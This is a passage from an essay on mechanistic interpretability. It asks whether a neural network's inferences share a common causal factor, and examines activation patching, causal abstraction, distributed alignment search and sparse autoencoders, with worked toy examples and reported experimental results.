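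### Are nearby inputs enough?

Budding accepts most of Davies's account but thinks that requiring a network's inputs to share an identical property is too strict. She requires only that the model place inputs with similar meanings near one another in its vector space. A shared mechanism can then recognise them and process them in the same way. On this view, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can may differ as long as they are close enough to engage the same mechanism.

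Budding bases this on the embedding layer, which supplies a language model's initial vectors and gives similar ones to words that occur in similar contexts. But when inputs contain the same word, even Davies's strict condition may hold in this layer, because a transformer normally starts with the same vector for "coffee" in every sentence, apart from any position information it adds. Smolensky's problem arises in the later layers, once attention has mixed in the context. Budding's weaker condition matters more for paraphrases that share no important word, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the tallest structure in Paris".

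Her condition does not specify a distance, and it would be hard to choose one. Network A shows why, if we measure the distance between two propositions by counting the digits in which their codes differ:

| Pair of propositions | Digits that differ, out of 16 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fish have scales / Fish have legs | 2 | true / false |
| Cats have paws / Cats have scales | 2 | true / false |
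| Dogs have fur / Fish have scales | 10 | true / true |

The distance between any two of the sixteen trained propositions ranges from two digits to ten. The network gives opposite answers to the two propositions in some of the closest pairs, and the same answer to both propositions in some of the most distant pairs. It also correctly answered "false" to "Cats have scales", which was not in the training set, even though the nearest trained proposition, "Cats have paws", is true.

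This does not refute Budding, because Ramsey and colleagues assigned the codes by hand, while a language model learns vectors that reflect how people use words. But learned vectors can cause the same difficulty. "Hot" and "cold" occur in many of the same contexts, so their vectors may be close together even though the two words lead to opposite conclusions. A model has to separate some nearby inputs and treat others alike, and we cannot tell which it will do from the distance between them.

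Two nearby inputs may produce the same answer through different components. Suppose one unit switches on for numbers below 0.5, another switches on for numbers above 0.5, and each has its own connection to "Paris". The inputs 0.49 and 0.51 use different units and connections, while 0.51 and 5, which are much further apart, use the same ones.

Close paraphrases are also too easy a test, because a list-like network can pass it. Networks usually compute continuous functions, which give almost the same output for two inputs that are close enough together. If a list-like network has a separate unit for each memorised sentence, and each unit also responds to slight variations of its sentence, the network will handle close paraphrases correctly without any mechanism common to the whole family. Correct answers are therefore better evidence of a common mechanism when the paraphrases are far apart.

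Budding acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways. In support, she cites experiments in which researchers edited a stored fact and the change carried over to paraphrases. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from changing the mechanism. But her argument then depends mostly on these experiments, and the nearness of the inputs only helps to explain how a shared mechanism could recognise them.

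### Sharing as a matter of degree

Smolensky, Davies and Budding all describe networks whose inferences have something in common without being exactly alike. It seems more informative to measure how much the inferences have in common than to give a yes-or-no answer. Davies's conclusion suggests this too, since a rule that describes a network approximately can do so more or less closely.

Any such measure depends on how we divide up the network. In the coffee network, we can measure the overlap between two cases by taking the smaller of their two activations for each unit and adding up the results. The cup and the can overlap by 0.6, which is 40 per cent of each case's total activation, and the same is true of the other two pairs. No unit is active in all three cases, so their joint overlap is zero. But if we measure along the direction that gives all the units equal weight, the three cases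 match completely. Saying that the inferences are "40 per cent shared" would therefore mean little unless the researcher also stated which components they compared.

Overlap in activity is also not enough to show a shared cause, because some of it may have no effect on the answer. A researcher should change the proposed component and record how each inference responds. Suppose removing a component halves the network's average confidence in a hundred conclusions about bachelors. It might have halved confidence in every conclusion, which would suggest one shared component with a backup. Or it might have removed fifty conclusions and left the other fifty unchanged, which would suggest at least two mechanisms. The average is the same in both cases, so the researcher needs the individual results to distinguish them.

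If changing a component affects inferences about ninety of the hundred bachelors and the remaining ten are all priests, the network may handle priests separately. If the ten have nothing obvious in common, the change may have been too weak. The researcher also needs to test unrelated inferences to see whether the component is specific to bachelors. Changing random components of the same size would show how much damage to expect by chance.

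How much sharing is enough depends on the purpose. A developer correcting a mistake may be satisfied with one change that fixes 95 per cent of cases, but a safety monitor that misses 5 per cent of cases may be inadequate.

### Four combinations

Davies was right that some distributed codes leave a family of inferences with no common cause, but distribution alone does not have this result. Localist and distributed codes can each support a shared cause or a list:

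| | One cause for the whole family | A separate cause for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Localist | One unit stands for "bachelor" and has one connection to "unmarried" | One unit stands for each man and has its own connection to the conclusion about him |
| Distributed | "Bachelor" is a fixed direction over many units, and one later unit reads it and activates "unmarried" | Each man has his own direction over many units, and each conclusion has its own weights for reading it |

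The distributed list is easy to mistake for a shared mechanism. Suppose Oscar's vector is (0.71, 0.71) and Elmer's is (−0.71, 0.71). The output "Oscar is unmarried" measures activity along Oscar's direction, "Elmer is unmarried" measures it along Elmer's, and each output switches on when its reading exceeds 0.6. With both units intact, each man's vector gives a reading of 1 at his own output and 0 at the other. If we delete the first unit, both men's readings at their own outputs fall to 0.5 and both conclusions fail, as if they had a common cause. If we instead remove Oscar's direction, only the conclusion about Oscar fails.

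## Testing for a shared cause by changing activations

We could expose the distributed list in the last example by removing Oscar's direction, because we had chosen the directions ourselves. In a trained network, a researcher first has to find the directions. A common method is to train a classifier, called a probe, on the network's activations. The researcher records activation vectors from sentences about bachelors and sentences about husbands, then fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about who is a bachelor.

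The network may not use the information a probe finds, as with the direction that detected all hundred bachelors in a list-like system. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler hypothetical example, a unit that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. More powerful probes can also memorise which activation vectors belong to bachelors, and would then succeed because of a list in their own weights.

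*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information in the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only whether the information is present. Researchers test the other two conditions by changing the activations.

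### Removing and replacing activations

The simplest such change is an ablation, which can remove a direction as well as a unit. If removing a direction makes the network fail on conclusions about bachelors but not on other questions, the network probably needed the information in that direction. But the later layers may also fail because their input is unlike any vector they received in training. As the memory chip example showed, losing the right answers is weaker evidence of a common factor than changing them all in a predictable way.

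Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model computed on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, such as an attention head, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component carries information that the model uses to locate landmarks. Ablating the component could only have made "Rome" less likely.

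If we replace a whole layer at every word, the answer has to become "Paris", because everything the model does afterwards depends on that layer. This would happen whether the model had a shared mechanism for landmarks or a separate entry for each, so the test is informative only if we replace a smaller part.

Researchers also call this operation an interchange intervention, especially when they use a simple model of the computation to predict the result of each swap. The base is the input the network is running on, and the source is the input that supplies the replacement.

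### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these predictions is causal abstraction. It compares the network with a high-level causal model, which has a few named variables and a rule for computing each one. An alignment assigns a part of the network to each variable and translates the activations of that part into the variable's values. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if the following two procedures always give the same result:

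- intervene on the network, then translate the outcome into high-level variables
- translate the intervention first, then carry it out on the high-level model

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree in this way even if we don't know where the network represents each variable. To find a common factor, we also need to know the location, so the alignment must give each variable its own part of the network.

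Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the idea with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden units, and it answers "yes" only if both inputs are 1. For our purposes, let the first input mean "unmarried" and the second "a man", so that "yes" means "bachelor". The obvious high-level model has one variable for each property and joins them with "and". The hidden units, however, mix the two:

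first unit = 0.94 × unmarried − 0.34 × man

second unit = 0.34 × unmarried + 0.94 × man

The network answers "yes" if the two units add up to more than 1.8.

| Person | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| married woman | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| married man | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | no |
| unmarried woman | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | no |
| unmarried man | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | yes |

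Suppose we align "unmarried" with the first unit, using a married man as the base and an unmarried man as the source. In the high-level model, giving the married man the source's value for "unmarried" makes him a bachelor, so the predicted answer is "yes". In the network, the source's 0.60 and the base's 0.94 add up to only 1.54, so the answer is "no".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts. There are sixteen combinations of base and source here, and the first unit fails only in the one we just tried, so its accuracy is 94 per cent. Such a figure means little without a baseline. Leaving the network unchanged would score 75 per cent, because many swaps should make no difference to the answer.

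### Learning which directions to swap

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, does not assume that each variable has its own units. It swaps only the part of the activation vector that lies along certain directions:

new activation = base + RᵀR(source − base)

Each row of R is a direction of length 1, perpendicular to the other rows. R(source − base) gives the difference between the source and the base along each of these directions. Multiplying by Rᵀ turns these differences back into a change to the units. The part of the base activation perpendicular to all the rows stays the same.

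In the small network, the direction (0.94, 0.34) carries "unmarried". We can test it with a married man, (−0.34, 0.94), as the base and an unmarried woman, (0.94, 0.34), as the source:

1. The source minus the base is (1.28, −0.60).
2. Its dot product with the direction is 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60 = 1.00.
3. Adding 1.00 times the direction to the base gives (0.60, 1.28).

The units now add up to 1.88, so the network answers "yes". The high-level model predicts this answer because "unmarried" from the woman and "man" from the married man together describe a bachelor, although neither of them is one. With this direction, the network gives the predicted answer in all sixteen swaps.

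In a larger network, nobody can work out the directions from the weights like this, so DAS finds them by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only R, so that the answers after each swap match the predictions as closely as possible. The researcher still has to choose a layer and the number of directions, although a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number.

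Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects as input and is trained to output "true" if both pairs match or both differ, and "false" if only one matches. Their high-level model first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first hidden layer, DAS reached 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the best alignment with separate groups of units and 50 per cent for guessing. They then searched the subspace for "the first pair matches" for a smaller part that encoded the identity of the first object, but found none that performed better than chance. The network seems to have a state for sameness that does not depend on which objects are the same, as a common factor would require.

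Their second experiment turned out differently. They trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "someone in a car" follows from "someone in a taxi". DAS found a subspace that appeared to represent whether the first word implies the second, again with 100 per cent accuracy. But this subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Swapping it replaces "taxi" and "car" with another pair of words, so accuracy could be perfect even if the later layers looked up the answer for each pair in a list.

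### A transfer test for common factors

DAS fits its directions to change a particular set of answers, so we cannot tell from success on those answers whether other inferences have the same cause. A better test is to fit the directions on one inference and then apply them to others without refitting.

Suppose we fit R on pairs such as "Oscar is a bachelor" (the base) and "Oscar is a husband" (the source), using only the question "Is Oscar married?". We then keep R fixed and try the same swap with other men and other questions:

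| What we test | Answer before the swap | Answer if the inferences share the state |
|---|---|---|
| Is Elmer married? | no | yes |
| Does Oscar have a wife? | no | yes |
| Is Oscar free to marry? | yes | no |
| Is Oscar an adult? | yes | yes |
| What is Oscar's job? | pilot | pilot |

If the swap works for Elmer and many other men, the network probably uses one state for the whole family of inferences from "bachelor" to "unmarried". The questions about a wife and about being free to marry test the stronger claim that the network reuses this state for other conclusions. The question about being free to marry also guards against mistaking a direction that merely makes "yes" more likely for this state, because the same swap must change the answer from "yes" to "no". The questions about age and work check that the swap does not disturb other information.

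A failed transfer is harder to interpret. If the directions work for Elmer but not for the question about a wife, we should fit new directions on that question. If the new ones succeed, the network probably uses at least partly different states for the two conclusions. If they fail too, the information may be in another layer, or the network may not store it along fixed directions. If the old directions don't work for Elmer either, they may have fitted the training sentences too closely. For example, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* that DAS results fluctuated considerably on unfamiliar sentences, while patching whole components, which involves no fitting, gave consistent results.

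Even a completely successful test would show only that there is a shared state, because the network could still have a separate gate for each man. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to intervene on the components that read the state, or on their weights.

### Swaps that create their own pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activations can change the answer through a pathway the network does not normally use. Suppose the first of two coordinates is 0 for husbands and 1 for bachelors, but has no effect on later units. The second coordinate controls the answer "unmarried", but is 0 for both groups. If we copy a bachelor's whole vector into a run about a husband, the state changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the answer stays the same. If we swap only along the direction (0.71, 0.71), the state changes to (0.5, 0.5), and the answer may change because the second coordinate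 has changed.

Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. They expect such pairs to be common in the hidden layers of MLPs. If a hidden layer has four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions have no effect on what the MLP adds to the stream. They found a real case in a model that had to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a drink to" with the right name. Using DAS, they found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that the model used that direction.

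Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarise it, a genuine representation can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a swap isn't misleading just because it involves such directions. Suppose we change the example so that husbands have the vector (0, 0) and bachelors (1, 1). The network still reads only the second coordinate, but bachelors and husbands now differ along the direction (0.71, 0.71). Swapping along it turns (0, 0) into (1, 1), and the answer changes for the same reason as it does in normal use.

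The same direction is therefore misleading in one network and genuine in the other. Swapping the whole vector distinguishes the two networks, because it has no effect in the first and its full effect in the second. In principle, the swap could also have no effect because two real contributions cancel out. Makelov and colleagues thought this was implausible as a general explanation, because it would require such cancelling pairs in very many layers.

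Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, judge learned swaps by comparing them with a swap of the whole vector. Learned swaps often change the output more. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this to the part of the difference that the learned swap leaves out, which would have changed the output in the opposite direction. Researchers have also taken the larger effect as a sign that DAS isolates a concept especially well. Suppose the source differs from the base by (1, 0), and the output depends on the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole vector raises the sum by 1. Swapping only along (0.92, 0.38) changes the state by (0.85, 0.35) and raises the sum by 1.2, because it leaves out a part that would have lowered the sum by 0.2. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest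 has an opposite effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 90 tasks in up to fourteen language models. At the last state before the output, copying the whole vector has the same effect as replacing the entire input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3, depending on the model. This was mainly because the usual training for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the input, it typically came within 3 per cent.

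The same comparison was made in six smaller models, at individual words in earlier layers. DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At one verb in a film review, copying the whole state had 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the review, while copying only the direction DAS learned had 86 per cent. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output but copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, though most of these changes were small.

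Using new examples in the transfer test does not remove this problem if the learned direction pushes the answer the same way for everyone. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess usually persisted on new examples of the same kind. A direction could therefore work for Elmer and a thousand other men without being part of how the network normally reaches its conclusion. Before fitting anything, a researcher should copy the whole state at the chosen site and check that the answers change.

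### Joining two unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that a learned swap can also join two directions that are neither disconnected nor dormant, but that a model uses for unrelated purposes. They call the result a parasite feature. In English, a subject's gender doesn't affect whether the verb is singular or plural. Yet they trained a swap in the model Pythia-1B that made plural verbs more likely when the source sentence had a female subject, a rule that no sensible account of the model would include.

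Their method was slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS because, after rotating the activation vector, it could also stretch and skew two of the resulting coordinates. They prove that a swap of this general kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They also prove a version for the pure rotations that ordinary DAS uses, but it requires stricter conditions.

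A second case is more worrying because the feature sounds plausible. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits add up to more than 9, so we carry a one to the tens. If a model has a component for carrying, replacing its state with its state from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should turn 91 into 81. Such a component would be a good candidate for a common factor, since every sum that needs a carry would use it. Llama 3.1 8B solves about 99 per cent of two-digit sums, and the flexible swap controlled the carry well.

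However, the model seemed to depend very little on the two dimensions that the researchers had found with the swap. Removing them lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. The researchers could also use the same difference between sums with and without a carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which would never happen with a genuine carry.

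They also suggest looking at the geometry. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, the two directions could be aligned. Another possible check is whether a swap produces activations unlike any the model produces on its own, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. This check would miss some parasite features, because the swap can move the model into a state that is normal for other inputs.

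The questions in the transfer test offer some protection against spurious swaps. A swap that connects an unrelated direction to the answer "married" could easily work for new men, but it is less likely to make the model say that Oscar has a wife and is not free to marry while leaving its answers about his age and job unchanged. If it did all this, its output side would have to be something that several conclusions share, even if its input side was spurious.

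### Backup components

Removing a subspace is a useful check on a swap, but a small loss of accuracy does not prove that the network never used the subspace. Makelov and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which later components of a language model became active after researchers disabled an earlier one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues mention the same possibility when discussing their result for carrying.

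Suppose the main component adds 2 to the score for "unmarried", and the network gives that answer if the score exceeds 1. A backup component adds nothing while the main one is working, but adds 2 if the main one fails. Ablating either component alone leaves the score at 2, which would suggest that neither matters, as with the two copies of the bachelor unit.

Two ablations can reveal the main component's role. Ablating both components together lowers the score to 0, which shows that at least one of them is necessary. Ablating the main component while holding the backup at its normal value of 0 also lowers the score to 0, which shows that the main component was producing the answer in the undisturbed network. Swaps need the same precaution, because a backup might also respond when the main component's value changes.

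Holding later components fixed also helps trace how a swap works. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their base-run values, the total excess effect of DAS over whole-state swaps fell by 58 per cent, while the whole-state swaps kept 90 per cent of their effect. Much of the excess had therefore come from changes to the model's attention patterns.

The main component can still be a causal common factor if it has a backup, because Davies's condition concerns what mediates the inferences when they actually occur. The backup matters more for controlling the network, because if a developer disabled the main component to stop a family of conclusions, the network would still reach them through the backup.

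### How flexible can an alignment be?

DAS assumes that a variable lies along fixed directions, which may not be true of some networks. One could instead let the alignment be any reversible function of the activations. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test then becomes uninformative, because almost any network can be aligned perfectly with almost any algorithm for the task it solves.

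The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

A flexible enough alignment can do the computation itself. Since every input has a distinct activation vector, the alignment can identify the input from that vector and look up the value of any variable. After a swap, it can produce an activation vector that makes the later layers give the answer the high-level model predicts. The alignment may thus contain a complete list of cases, and a shared variable in the high-level model may exist nowhere in the network.

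Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that flexible alignments can do something similar in practice. Their task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and their high-level model had one variable for the order in which the names appear. Their non-linear alignments reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. With one larger model, a sufficiently complex alignment was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear alignments followed the model's own performance much more closely.

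However, an alignment trained on one set of names had low accuracy when tested on another. The proof shows that a perfect alignment exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples or that a learned alignment would work on new inputs. This is a good reason to require that alignments transfer to new inputs. But the parasite features show that neither transfer to new names nor a restriction to linear alignments is enough on its own.

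More than one algorithm may also fit the same network, according to Sutter, Minder and colleagues' account of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). So even if a model with a shared bachelor variable aligns well with a network, a model without that variable may align equally well. Researchers should compare rival high-level models on swaps where the models predict different answers. For example, in the experiment with two pairs of objects, Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested a model whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object. DAS could align this model with the network no better than chance.

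Geiger, Harding and Icard draw a more moderate conclusion from the proof. They hold that a system implements a computation only if a suitable alignment exists, which may involve first redescribing the system in new variables. They are inclined to think that such an alignment is enough to explain one precisely defined task, because we can use even a complicated alignment to work out how to control the system.

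In their example, a circuit solves the task with two pairs of objects. One part represents whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer in a single step. No part represents whether the second pair matches. But the first pair's result and the final answer are the same exactly when the second pair matches, so an alignment can define the missing variable by comparing them. We can intervene on this variable, but only by replacing the function that a part computes, not just its current value.

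Many people would deny that this circuit checks whether the second pair matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace such doubts to our usual expectation that an explanation will predict what a system does with inputs we haven't tried. For example, if a child uses a general mechanism for sameness to judge whether two faces show the same expression, two arrows should engage that mechanism too. An alignment helps us make such predictions only if it uses parts native to how the system works, so that new inputs can engage the same parts.

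This is also the right standard for a common factor. Davies asks what produces the network's inferences, so a component that exists only because of a clever redescription should not count, even if we can use it to control the answers. Restricting alignments to linear ones is a reasonable way to exclude most such cases, but it can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a way no linear alignment can capture. In 2025, they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly. A linear alignment can capture a plane, such as the one that holds the days of the week, because R can have two rows.

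Some evidence suggests that linear alignments help with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used them to locate variables inside language models and could then predict how well the models would handle changed versions of a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. An alignment that only listed the original inputs would not have helped with a new currency.

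## Learning a dictionary of components

Distributed alignment search tests a high-level model, so a researcher first has to guess which variables the network might use. Nobody could list every concept in a large language model in advance. With dictionary methods, researchers can find candidate components without such a guess. The best known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

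### From shared units to separate entries

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes one number for each dictionary entry, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to rebuild the activation vector. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the activation vector and z is the list of numbers for the entries, usually far longer than h. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. Each column of D is the direction belonging to one entry, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c by gradient descent to reduce

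loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. In the simplest version, σ is a ReLU, the penalty is the sum of the numbers in z (the L1 penalty), and α sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Newer versions build the sparsity into σ. TopK keeps only the k largest numbers, BatchTopK applies a similar limit to a whole batch of vectors, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry.

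Suppose a layer of two units stores three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart: "bachelor" as (1, 0), "violin" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "harbour" as (−0.5, −0.87). Training has found these directions, the encoder reads each one with a dot product, and b and c are zero. The activation vector (−1, 1.73) then goes through these steps:

1. The encoder's dot products are −1 for "bachelor", 2 for "violin" and −1 for "harbour".
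2. The ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, so z is (0, 2, 0).
3. The decoder multiplies the violin direction by 2, which gives (−1, 1.73) again, apart from rounding.
4. The reconstruction error is zero and the penalty is 2, so with α = 0.1 the loss is 0.2.

The encoder turns a distributed code into a localist one. In the layer, "violin" is a pattern over two units that also help represent other concepts, but in z it has its own entry, so a researcher can delete "violin" by setting one number to zero before decoding. As with the five concepts in the pentagon, this works well only when few concepts are active together.

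The localist code exists only in the autoencoder, because the network's later layers receive h, not z. The reconstruction can also lose much of the information in h. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries. The altered model predicted text only about as well as GPT-4 had after 10 per cent of its training.

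Even an accurate entry describes only a state, so it cannot show whether the inferences that start from it also share a processor.

### How a dictionary can hide a shared cause

As a dictionary grows, several narrower entries often replace a general one. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation entry that splits into entries for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. If the network responds to punctuation in general, the larger dictionary lacks an important component.

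When a dictionary splits a concept into several entries, one shared cause can look like several separate causes. Suppose a network's conclusion "unmarried" depends only on the first of three coordinates, while the other two record whether a man is a priest or a student. A large dictionary might contain "bachelor priest" as (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "bachelor student" as (0.8, 0, 0.6). Deleting the first entry stops only the conclusions about priests, and deleting the second stops only those about students, just as damage to separate items in List would. But removing the direction (1, 0, 0) stops them all. The two entries have a dot product of 0.64, which suggests that they share something, and a researcher who finds such a group should test its common direction before concluding that the causes are separate. Tests of single entries can also understate how much a concept contributes to the network's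 computation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that each piece of a split feature gives a diluted signal because no piece has the concept's full effect.

A general entry can also stay in the dictionary but fail to activate in some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption and traced it to the reward for sparsity. Suppose every priest in the data is a bachelor, and the network stores "bachelor" as (1, 0) and "priest" as (0, 1). A priest's vector is then (1, 1). With one entry for each concept, both are active at strength 1 and the L1 penalty is 2. If the priest entry points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can produce the same vector alone at a strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41 without making the reconstruction worse. Training therefore favours a dictionary in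 which the bachelor entry is inactive for priests.

Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four known features, one present 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the entry for the common feature stopped firing whenever both were present, and the entry for the rarer feature pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

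They then found absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, which had to name the first letter of a word. One dictionary had an entry that seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it did not fire on "short". An entry for the word "short" fired instead. That entry had only about a fifth of the main entry's similarity to the direction for S, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting it affected the model's answer far more than deleting any other entry. Deleting only the part of it that remained after removing the S direction had no significant effect.

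The model therefore seems to have used the same direction for "short" as for other words beginning with S, and the exception existed only in the dictionary. A researcher who deleted the main entry and found "short" unaffected could easily have concluded that the model had memorised that word separately. Similarly, if a component affects ninety bachelors but not ten priests, a researcher should check whether a more specific entry has absorbed the general direction before concluding that the network treats priests differently.

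Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of dictionaries they examined. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Researchers measured these rates using directions they found by training probes on labelled words, assuming that the probes identify what the model uses. The ablations on "short" support that assumption, but only for one word in one dictionary.

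### How a dictionary can merge separate causes

The same penalty can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose "bachelor" and "lives alone" nearly always occur together in the data. The network stores them as (1, 0) and (0, 1), with no link between them, and infers "unmarried" from the first and "cooks for one" from the second. The penalty is again 2 for separate entries and 1.41 for a joint entry, so the dictionary may contain only the joint entry. Deleting that entry stops both inferences, as if they had a common cause.

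The error shows up in rare exceptions, such as a bachelor who lives with his parents. His vector is (1, 0), and the network infers that he is unmarried but not that he cooks for one. The joint entry reconstructs his vector as (0.5, 0.5), which is a poor match. A researcher who suspects a common factor should therefore look for inputs in which one supposed part occurs without the other, even if these inputs are too rare to have much effect on the autoencoder's average error.

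A low average error is weak evidence in any case. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 autoencoders trained on artificial data with known features. None recovered the full set, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. None merged features in the way theory had predicted either, so real training may fail in messier ways than the bachelor examples suggest. An entry can also make sense to a human reader without reflecting anything the network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights still produced entries with plausible explanations.

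### Different dictionaries for the same network

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same dictionary entries if those entries are the network's own components. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall, and counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The dictionaries shared 42 per cent of about 32,000 entries for Pythia 160M and 30 per cent of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

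Many of the unshared entries had good explanations, so one training run can miss components found in another. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and those trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than those using TopK. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

The choice of dictionary size raises a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) reports that neither a small dictionary nor a large one gave a complete list of basic parts. Inserting some of the large dictionary's entries into the small one improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionary had been incomplete. Training a second autoencoder on the large dictionary's directions showed that many of them were combinations of simpler ones.

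Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial defence. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and measured how often each entry of one dictionary had a close match in the others. On average, an entry had a match about 75 per cent of the time, but most entries recurred either nearly always or almost never. The average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figure, because the matching criterion compared only decoder directions and the model was small. The unstable entries tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Because these entries fire rarely, the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the stable entries still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

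As a group, the unstable entries occupied roughly the same subspace in every run, although their individual directions differed. This could happen with the circle of weekdays, which lies in the same plane each time. One dictionary might divide that plane along the directions for Monday and Wednesday, and another along those for Tuesday and Friday. A common factor could be the whole plane. No single entry would then reveal it, and comparing entries between runs would make it look unstable.

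### Using entries to detect and steer

Dictionary entries might still be useful for interpreting or controlling a model even if they are not the model's own components. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the automatically written labels of dictionary entries, which should have favoured the dictionaries. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that expressed it, and the study compared dictionary entries with methods that learned from 144 labelled examples.

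In the detection test, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In the steering test, the researchers added a concept's direction to the activations while the model answered an unrelated instruction. Another model then gave the answer a combined score from 0 to 2, based on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
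| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary entry with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
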